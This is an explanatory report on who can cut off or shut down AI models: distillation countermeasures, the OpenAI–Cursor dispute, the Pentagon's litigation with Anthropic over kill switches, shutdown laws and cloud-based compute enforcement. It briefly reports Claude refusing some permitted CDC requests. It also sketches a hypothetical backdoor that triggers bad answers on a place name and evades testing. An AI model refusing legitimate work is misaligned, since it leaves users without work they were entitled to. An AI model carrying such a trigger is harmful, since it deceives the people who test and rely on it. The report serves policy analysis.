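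A supplier can reduce what a banned customer keeps only by changing the answers before it sends them. Anthropic says it is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers. A supplier can, for example, show a short summary of a model's reasoning and withhold the full version. DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly tried to extract that reasoning from Claude, DeepSeek by asking it to write out the thinking behind an answer step by step. But a summary also makes it harder for an honest programmer to see where the model went wrong.

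### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a popular AI program for writing software, let users choose among models made by different companies. If it had lost its contract with OpenAI and kept offering GPT models through someone else's account, OpenAI would have noticed at once. A developer that distils a model can hide its source more easily, because it never has to show anyone where its training data came from.

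Musk's company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms, citing Musk's testimony about xAI and an earlier breach of contract by Twitter, which is also now part of SpaceX.

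Cursor had 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. During that time, OpenAI kept its existing models running but refused to supply new ones. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so from then on Cursor's users apparently could not get Astra under the Cursor contract. The refusal to supply new models was the only part of OpenAI's plan that took effect.

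Cursor could probably have managed without OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He had an interest in making the loss look small, but Cursor could still offer Anthropic's Claude and models of its own. It also already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division, according to Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

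OpenAI was also willing to let Cursor's users come back individually. They could enter their own OpenAI API keys in Cursor's settings and pay OpenAI directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that such a key would have worked for chat and some agent tasks, but not for autocomplete or agents running in the cloud. Users could also install OpenAI's own coding assistant, Codex, inside Cursor. Either way, each developer would have had an account with OpenAI, so OpenAI could have banned one developer without affecting the rest.

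Cursor did not have to replace OpenAI's models. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the program now offers every GPT-6 model, including Astra.

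OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Neither theory has been confirmed.

The new agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but the companies have not published the details. OpenAI can count the requests from Grok Build and look for the patterns Anthropic described. It can't similarly monitor what SpaceX does with the answers, so it may have to rely on audits, whistleblowers or another admission in court to learn whether SpaceX is training Grok on them.

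## Claude on Pentagon networks: can the supplier switch it off?

OpenAI and Anthropic could close customers' API accounts because they controlled access to the running models. But a model can also run on machines its developer can't reach. In March 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic as a supplier, partly because it feared the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic swore that it could not do this, and the government later stopped relying on the claim that it could.

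### The quarrel and the two lawsuits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon included bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

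Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it in public (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September, upholding the other designation. That designation remains in force for defence contractors, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

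Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

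### What the government feared and what Anthropic swore

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the California designation. He warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March, he told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the department's use of Claude.

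Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, denied this in a sworn declaration. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff can't log into the department's systems to modify or disable a model.

According to Lin's order, Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands the model over to the department or a main contractor. It can't see what military users ask Claude, and it can't access, alter or shut down the copy they are using. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the old one, and the cloud provider and the department test each new model before approving it for use.

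Anthropic could not even enforce its two prohibitions by technical means. The commercial version of Claude has monitoring that can intervene when it detects harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. If the military had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic might never have found out, and it could only have sought a remedy under the contract.

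In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and wrote only about the risk from model updates. The government later told Lin that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But the department knows its own networks and had a strong interest in proving him wrong. It had also begun an audit for malicious changes to the Anthropic technology it was using, and did not claim in court to have found any. His account is therefore fairly convincing for Claude on the department's systems. It doesn't apply to the ordinary Claude API, which Anthropic can switch off.

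### What the judges made of it

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic lacked the access Michael had described. The D.C. Circuit judges were more interested in how Claude might behave. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked about the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

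Katsas later wrote the majority opinion. He reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the department could reasonably fear more such refusals. The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into a product counts as manipulation even if the supplier means well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion's test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The statute in the California case is narrower and requires an "adversary".

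A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it works even on a network with no connection to Anthropic. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A refusal like that could be as harmful as a shutdown to an officer in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic can't add refusals to a model after delivering it, so the Pentagon can test the model for them before relying on it.

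The parties still disagree about whether such tests are good enough. A developer could in principle train a model to give bad answers only when a certain place name appears in the request, and testers who never tried that name would miss it. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate. She also pointed out that the department decides when to install a new model, and that many other technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update.

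Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the Washington ruling. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion or deception, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On her reading, a supplier that openly states its restrictions is not a supply-chain risk.

### Who holds the switch

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on where the model runs:

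| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who can install a new version | Can the customer keep using it against the developer's will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | No |
| Cloud company's service | Cloud company | Cloud company, once the developer supplies it | Only if the cloud company keeps running it |
| Isolated system run for the customer | Whoever operates the system | The operator, with the customer's approval | Yes, if the operator cooperates |
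| Customer's own machines, with published weights | Customer | Customer | Yes |

A developer that runs the service itself can refuse any request, as Anthropic did after the export-control letter in June. It can also replace the model or add a filter without the customer doing anything. If the developer rents its servers, their owner could also shut down the service.

A cloud company can also host a developer's model. The developer gives it a copy of the weights, and the cloud company runs the model and bills the customers. Amazon's AWS says that its model-hosting service, Bedrock, copies models into accounts that AWS staff operate and the developers can't enter. A developer therefore needs Amazon's help to withdraw a model from Bedrock. Amazon would probably agree, because its contracts with developers are valuable, but it might insist on a notice period or consult its lawyers first. It could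 also close a customer's account against the developer's wishes.

Some cloud marketplaces only handle billing and pass requests on to the model's developer, so the developer can stop the service even though the customer's account is with the cloud company. A customer worried about losing access needs to find out who runs the model.

In an isolated system, the weights run on machines with no connection to the developer. The developer delivers the files, the operator loads them, and the customer tests and approves the model. After that, the developer can stop the model only by persuading or forcing the operator to turn it off. Claude on the department's classified networks seems to work this way. AI News identifies the cloud provider as AWS, and Ramasamy said both the provider and the government must approve any update.

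If Anthropic ended its contract and told the department to stop using Claude, the copy would keep running, just as a smuggled server keeps running after General Prohibition Ten makes its use illegal. Anthropic could sue, but when the federal government uses a copyrighted or patented work without permission, US law generally allows the owner to recover only money. The same limit protects contractors that act with the government's consent, so Anthropic would struggle to get a court to order either the department or AWS to turn the model off.

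AWS might still refuse to run Claude if its contract with Anthropic no longer covered the model. The department would then lose Claude if it had no copy of the weights. It would be in a stronger position if it had the weights and its own staff to run them.

A developer could keep the ability to shut off its model even on an isolated system if it planned ahead. For example, it could encrypt the weights and require a new key every month, similar to the permits proposed for AI chips. Ramasamy's declaration implies that Anthropic has no such arrangement on the department's systems, and a military customer would be unlikely to accept one.

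The Pentagon case therefore supports the narrow conclusion that whoever operates the machines and holds usable weights controls whether a model keeps running, and that may not be the developer. The developer can still refuse to supply the next version, which matters a great deal when models improve every few months. But this is denial rather than withdrawal, because the customer keeps the model it already has.

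The Washington ruling may encourage companies that want defence contracts to deliver models they can't turn off. The National Law Review warns that, on the majority's reading, the government could treat an ordinary online software company as a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

### Published weights

Nobody can withdraw a model once the public has downloaded its weights. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the model WizardLM-2 and removed it soon afterwards because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then, users had saved copies, and some reposted them. The licence allowed reposting, but a stricter one would not have deleted the copies users had saved.

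The developer of a published model can stop distributing it and keep later versions private. A government can order websites to remove the files, which makes the model harder for new users to find. Neither step affects existing copies. But many people use published models through a cloud service, and the provider can cut them off as easily as it can cut off Claude users. People who lose access to a published model this way can download the weights and run them elsewhere, if they can find enough accelerators.

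### How long the government gave itself

The government didn't stop using Claude at once. Trump gave agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue to serve the department for up to that long. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. The General Services Administration said the same day that it would immediately suspend Anthropic's models on USAi, its service for other agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. An employee who used Claude to draft letters could switch to another chatbot or write the letters without one.

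The military had built Claude into intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that removing it would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to change how they feed data into their models and reconsider how they share data in real time with intelligence agencies, which also use Claude widely. Contractors had to find and replace Claude in their own products.

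Six months is a long time to keep depending on a supplier that might sabotage operations, and Lin found that the government had not shown any urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit, however, accepted that the department needed to act quickly. A gradual withdrawal can make sense even when the danger is real, because removing Claude overnight could have disrupted the operations the department wanted to protect.

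The department could plan on a six-month transition partly because Anthropic couldn't turn off the deployed copy. Trump nevertheless threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Customers of an ordinary API get only as much time as the supplier or their contract allows, and Fable 5's users got none.

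The Pentagon apparently missed its own 180-day deadline for removing Claude. ETV Bharat reported that the D.C. Circuit's ruling on 25 September, more than three weeks after the deadline, allowed the removal to continue. News reports cited in Lin's order also suggest that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, about six weeks after Hegseth declared the company a risk.

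## Laws that require or permit a shutdown

Legislators who write AI safety laws have mostly worried that nobody could stop a dangerous model in time, whereas the Pentagon feared that a supplier might switch off a model it needed. A law can require a company to build a way to stop its model in advance, or it can let an official order a stop and leave the company to work out how. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was an order of the second kind. Anthropic had no way to cut off only foreigners, so it complied by cutting off every user.

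California's Senate Bill 1047, the EU's AI Act and a US proposal on cloud customers assign responsibility for shutdowns differently. Only the EU's powers are in force.

| Text | Who has to act | Trigger | What stops | How the affected company can object | Must the ability to stop exist beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, developers | Developer | Its own written conditions, or a court order | Training, and every copy the developer controls | In court | Yes |
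| SB 1047, computing clusters | Cluster operator | None specified | The customer's machines | Under its contract | Yes |
| US proposal of 2024 | Cloud provider | A Commerce Department finding about malicious cyber activity | Accounts of a foreign person or from a foreign country | In court | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model's developer | A request or urgent decision by the European Commission | Supply of the model in the EU | To the Commission, then in the EU courts | No |

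### California's Senate Bill 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modified versions of them.

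Before starting to train one, a developer had to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". That meant stopping the training, the finished model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. The developer also had to write down the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. When carrying out a shutdown, it had to consider whether stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that depended on it.

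The bill did not define "promptly" or require a shutdown drill. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was meeting its duties. Depending on how strict the auditor was, the developer might have had to demonstrate a shutdown or only provide a document describing one. A state agency would have written rules for these audits and could have specified which was required.

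No official could have ordered a shutdown under SB 1047. The state's attorney general could have sued for an injunction, but that would have taken longer than the developer acting on its own. The main fine for developers would have applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk. For a first violation, it would have been capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. A developer whose shutdown mechanism didn't work would mainly have risked a court order to fix it, as long as the failure hadn't caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

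### Copies the developer does not control

SB 1047 counted even an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so a developer's shutdown duty depended on which copies it controlled. A developer that ran a model on its own servers and also published the weights had to be able to shut down the copies on its servers, but not those other people had downloaded. It was less clear whether a developer controlled a copy on a service such as Amazon's Bedrock, which it can withdraw only with the cloud company's help.

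The first version of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown more broadly. Wiener narrowed the definition after developers of open models objected, correctly, that they could not stop copies on other people's computers. The narrower duty did not address dangerous models whose weights were already public. Because access to such models could not be revoked, the bill tried to prevent their release by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

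California's later law, Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. A developer must also describe how it would respond to such an incident, and its plan may include switching the model off. Senate Bill 53 leaves out the earlier bill's duties on companies that run computing clusters.

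### The separate duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 would have required a company that rented out a very large cluster to be able to shut down a customer's machines. This would have helped if the developer refused to stop its model or lost control of it.

The bill defined a cluster as connected machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At the H100's 8-bit speed of about 1,979 trillion operations per second, that is

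10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s,

or nearly 67 times as many as the November 2026 export rule allows before a licence is needed. Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Heim and colleagues assume that real training uses about 34 percent of the theoretical speed, which makes it 34 days. An operator would therefore have had about a month in which to notice a training run and stop it.

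The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then had to find out who the customer was, how it paid and whether it intended to train such a model. It also had to log the IP addresses the customer connected from and keep its records for seven years. An analysis for the California Assembly treated the ability to shut down the customer's resources as part of these know-your-customer requirements.

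An operator can close an account with tools it already has, so this part of the duty would have been easy to meet. But the bill didn't specify when operators should do so, and it gave customers no right to a warning or an appeal. The annual audits covered only developers. An operator that ignored its duties risked a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation. At the illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, an operator renting out 50,500 H100s earns that much in 20 minutes.

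The cluster duty also applied only when the cluster's operator had a customer. A developer that trained models in its own data centre would have been responsible for its own shutdown, and no outside operator could have acted if it failed.

### The US proposal on cloud customers

The federal government proposed checks on cloud customers in January 2024, shortly before Wiener introduced his bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US providers of rented computing power to verify their foreign customers' identities. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the providers' foreign resellers would have to do the same, and that the checks would cover beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer. Providers would also have to report foreigners who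 trained large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks.

The proposal's "special measures" would let the Commerce Department prohibit or restrict cloud transactions involving people or countries engaged in malicious cyber activity that used US cloud services (Mayer Brown, 2024). This power rests on a January 2021 executive order that covers maintaining an account as well as opening one, so the department could order providers to cut off existing customers as well as turn away new ones.

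Shenzhen University bought AWS time through Yunda Technology. If Yunda counted as a reseller, the proposal would require it to verify the university's identity. But renting H100s for an ordinary research project is not malicious cyber activity, so Commerce couldn't bar the university on that ground. The university could still lose access under a measure that applied to all customers in China.

Heim and colleagues pointed out a similar limit for AI safety. The special measures depend on evidence of past cyber misuse, so they wouldn't let the government stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later. They also don't apply to American customers.

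Under the 2021 order, Commerce must consider the harm to legitimate business before it imposes a measure. A customer that lost its account could try to challenge the decision in a US court, but a foreign company with little connection to the United States might have trouble claiming constitutional rights there. The proposal relies on providers being able to close accounts but doesn't call for them to test this. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that Commerce could exempt providers from its requirements.

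The proposal has apparently never become binding. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on AI training. He left in place the 2021 order he had signed at the end of his first term, which is the basis for the identity checks and special measures. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, still called the rule a draft in autumn 2025. Cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers in spring 2026, and there is no sign that Commerce has issued a final rule since.

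Section 744.24 has introduced some customer checks at data centres abroad but none at those in the United States, where the 2024 proposal would have done the most to identify foreign customers.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

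Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a developer restrict the supply of its model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can ask for safety measures if its evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The article sets no separate test for withdrawing a model, beyond the general condition that the request must be "necessary and appropriate". A developer can try to avoid a withdrawal by offering safety commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic negotiated commitments with Commerce to restore access to Fable 5, but only after it had taken the model down.

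The European Commission can also move faster. Its procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected interest. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a violation.

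A developer might challenge this power in court. The AI Act authorized the Commission to set detailed procedures, and an order to take a model off the market goes well beyond procedure. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, provides for interim measures in the law itself.

In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can then see the evidence against it. Different safeguards apply to a withdrawal. According to the AI Act's introduction, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, the authority must give reasons and normally allow a company at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an urgent case, the authority may hear the company only afterwards. The company can then ask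 the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but the decision stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

The AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to build or test a way of withdrawing them. Its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, require a stop button or something similar for the person supervising the system. Pressing it wouldn't withdraw the underlying model from anyone else.

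### What it would mean to recall a model

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for models. A system is the finished product, such as a chatbot, and the model is the component that produces its answers. Article 93 refers to the recall and withdrawal of models without defining the terms again, so the Commission would probably have to adapt the definitions for systems.

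Withdrawal means "any measure aiming to prevent" a system still in the supply chain from being made available. Recall applies once users have the system, and covers measures to have it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled.

Suppose a Canadian company sells API access to a model to a Dutch hospital. The company has also published the model's weights, and a German engineering firm has downloaded them. The Commission finds a serious risk and asks the company to recall the model.

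The company can refuse all API requests from European accounts within minutes. It doesn't need to know anyone's nationality, because the AI Act applies to the EU market and the company knows where its customers are billed. Withdrawal and recall differ little for an API, because refusing requests achieves both.

Taking the published weights off websites would amount to a withdrawal. To recall the German firm's copy, the company could explain the danger to the firm and ask it to delete the files. The company could also end the firm's right to use them if the licence allows. It can't make the copy stop working, and having the files sent back would achieve nothing because the firm could keep a duplicate.

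The company might still have complied, because the definition requires only a measure "aiming to" achieve a recall. On that reading, a letter would be enough, even if the German firm kept using the model. If the Commission insisted on results, an EU court would be unlikely to uphold a fine, because the company can't deliver them.

If the firm had built the model into a dangerous product, German regulators could order the firm itself to take the product off the market or out of service. This would work only against companies the regulators could identify, so it would not stop someone who had downloaded the weights anonymously.

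### Using cloud providers as enforcers

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should help enforce AI rules, because even a developer that ignores a regulator needs computing power to train and run its models. Few companies can supply enough of it for the largest models, so a regulator could reach many developers through a handful of providers. The researchers compare this to how governments rely on banks to stop illicit payments and on airlines to refuse certain passengers.

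A law could forbid a provider to start a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. If the developer used more computing power than permitted, the provider would pause the run. Providers could also cut off a finished model that was causing harm.

Heim and colleagues thought the US government would need new legal authority for this. They also called for formal rules on who may use computing power at a given scale, and for a clear division of responsibility between regulators and providers.

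Providers could miss a forbidden training run if the developer disguised the pattern of computing and network traffic that marks a large run, and they might stop legitimate work that resembles a forbidden run. Wrongly stopping 50,500 H100s for eight days, the length of time Nayara lost its services, would waste about $29 million at $3 per chip-hour.

The main safeguard is that few customers are this large. A provider with 20 of them can ask each one to declare what it is doing, check the answer against how the machines behave, and call the customer before stopping anything. Anthropic can't do that for millions of API users. Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient, which can be expensive when the run costs tens of millions of dollars.

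Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen legal limit would also make it hard for a developer to hide a training run by splitting it among providers. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the next generation of models needs 10²⁷, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each one's share below the limit. Few companies can offer that much computing power, and splitting the run would slow the training.

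### Privacy and the right to object

Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' files, and many customers encrypt them. Lu argues that the US government could violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, if it forced providers to search customers' data. Forcing providers to write decryption tools could also violate the First Amendment's ban on compelled speech, because American courts can treat computer code as speech.

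Lu sees much less of a problem with reporting plain measurements, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long. The 2024 proposal would also have required providers to report training runs based partly on what the resulting model might be able to do, but it gave no method for judging this. A provider might have had to inspect the customer's data to find out.

Heim and colleagues' plan relies mostly on information that providers already collect for billing and maintenance, which fits Lu's distinction fairly well. They suggest that providers report only customers they have reasonable grounds to suspect of a violation. Where billing records aren't enough, Heim and colleagues have some hope for confidential computing, which uses protected areas inside the chips to prove a fact about a customer's work, such as which safety test the customer ran, without revealing the rest.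 When they wrote, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use.

Enforcement by providers also raises the problem of due process, a person's right to know the case against them and answer it. A developer may lose access to its machines because of a police tip that the provider is not allowed to share. Heim and colleagues want the government to pair any new enforcement powers with a way for developers to appeal and to correct violations, but they don't work out the details. Appeals would have to be quick, because if a developer took three months to win one and get its account back, its competitors might have released a better model in the meantime.

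The approach is weakest against the largest developers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to enforce the rules against itself. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that rent from them, and could lose a lot of money by stopping those developers' work. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers for such cases.

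## Renting computing power instead of selling chips

If cloud providers can enforce rules on their customers, a government may prefer that foreign companies it doesn't fully trust rent AI chips rather than buy them. It could then have the service stopped if a customer turned out to be working for an army or relations with the customer's country got worse. American researchers have made this case about China since 2023. An early example, CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America’s AI Problems* (2023), calls the chip controls too blunt because they apply to every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses.

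### What a government can control

In December 2023, Heim and Egan, then at GovAI and Harvard's Kennedy School, answered a BIS request for comments on Chinese companies' use of rented chips. They compared what a government can control in each case:

| What the government wants to control | Chips after a sale | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access | Only the first destination, not later resale | The provider can block countries, if it checks its users well enough |
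| Who uses it | Only the first buyer | The provider can keep verifying customers and refuse those who fail |
| What they use it for | No control | The provider sees how much computing a customer uses, which suggests the size of the project |
| Whether use can be limited or stopped later | No control | The provider can restrict or stop it at any time |

The right-hand column describes what providers could do, and most of it depends on know-your-customer checks that no US law required at the time. Providers could do less in the third row than in the others, because metering 20,000 chips tells them that a project is large but not whether the customer is training a chatbot or a program that picks military targets. Heim and Egan also noted that functions built into chips might one day improve the options in the left-hand column.

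They advised BIS against a blanket ban on renting to China. They thought a ban would make American providers lose customers, give China another reason to develop its own chips, and send demand to countries with fewer rules. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) had also advised against controlling Chinese customers' access, mainly because such a control did not seem feasible.

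Heim and Egan wanted to bar only companies on the Entity List, and only from using very large amounts of computing. They set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, which they estimated would take 48,000 H100s 60 days and cost at least $350 million. If the government later found models of this size dangerous, it could quickly extend the restriction to other Chinese customers.

The plan relies on checks proposed two months earlier in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). A provider would record a large customer's directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registers, and ask what the computing was for. It would report high-risk customers to the government. Signs of risk include unclear funding, managers who also work for research institutions in a country of concern, and requests for far more computing than today's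 best models need.

In their comment to BIS, the two researchers proposed adding warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the limit. They also suggested using private set intersection to catch customers who split their work among providers. This technique lets two companies find out which customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists.

### The argument since 2025

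In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the H20 chip in China. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) responded that renting would earn American companies more, because Nvidia would sell the chips to a provider such as Amazon, which would also earn money by renting them out. The paper argued that renting would also give the United States lasting influence, since every renewal is a chance to negotiate, while a company that buys chips replaces them only every three to four years.

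Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares selling chips to selling generators, and renting out computing power to supplying electricity. The seller of a generator has no say in what the buyer powers with it, while an electricity company controls supply and price for as long as the customer needs power. The article also disputes the claim by Nvidia's supporters that its software would keep Chinese developers loyal. It says that Google and Anthropic have moved much of their work from Nvidia's chips to other designs, and that Chinese companies have even stronger reasons to do so.

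That example also counts against renting, because a provider that can end a rental still can't stop the customer from leaving. Anthropic rents chips in Amazon's and Google's data centres, and this did not stop it from changing to another kind of chip.

The argument about renewals also depends on contracts being short. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing power in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). A government that waited for those contracts to run out would have fewer chances to negotiate than a chip maker whose customer came back to buy every four years. The government could order a cut-off earlier, but the provider would lose years of expected income.

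US policy moved towards sales in January 2026, when BIS opened the way for exports of the H200 to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies could buy almost a million of these chips under the new policy. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) accepts that some sales will happen and argues that the rules should aim to keep America's total computing power ahead of China's. By that measure, a chip sold to China adds to China's total for as long as it works, rather than only until a rental ends.

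Renting computing power to a customer one doesn't trust makes sense only if the provider notices misuse and is willing to act on it, the government has authority over the provider, and the provider cuts off access before the harm occurs.

### Noticing misuse

Providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan points out that they are technically able to. Some sell "confidential" services designed to make this monitoring impossible.

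Heim and Egan reply that a provider doesn't need to see a customer's data to recognize a very large training run. In 2023, renting more than 512 accelerators usually meant negotiating with the provider, who often designed the cluster for the customer. During training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange data mostly with one another, whereas a finished model that serves the public sends a steady stream of answers to many addresses, with demand usually dropping at night. Cloud companies already look for unusual patterns like these to catch customers who mine cryptocurrency against the rules.

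These signs show that someone is training a large model, which is not misuse in itself. The provider still has to find out who the customer is and what the model is for. It can ask the customer, but Egan and Heim concede that the answer is hard to verify. Issues in Science and Technology describes providers' knowledge of their large customers as "informal awareness" and considers it insufficient.

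Two rentals that Tan describes show which customers a limit of 10²⁶ operations would catch. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. If INF Tech's chips were also B200s, they were equivalent to about 5,200 H100s and would have needed about 18 months to reach the limit on Heim and Egan's assumptions. Tencent's would reach it in about 84 days. With that limit, a provider would almost certainly notice Tencent but might never have checked INF Tech.

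A customer can also stay below the limit by splitting its work across several clusters. Members of a working group on export controls told Tang and Tran that if a developer could split a job over about ten clusters, the limit might have to be ten times lower. Providers would then have to examine more lawful customers, and compare payments and working patterns across accounts to find those that belonged to the same customer. Other members thought that even a lower limit would affect few people, because ordinary research uses far less computing than the largest training runs.

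### Giving up the revenue

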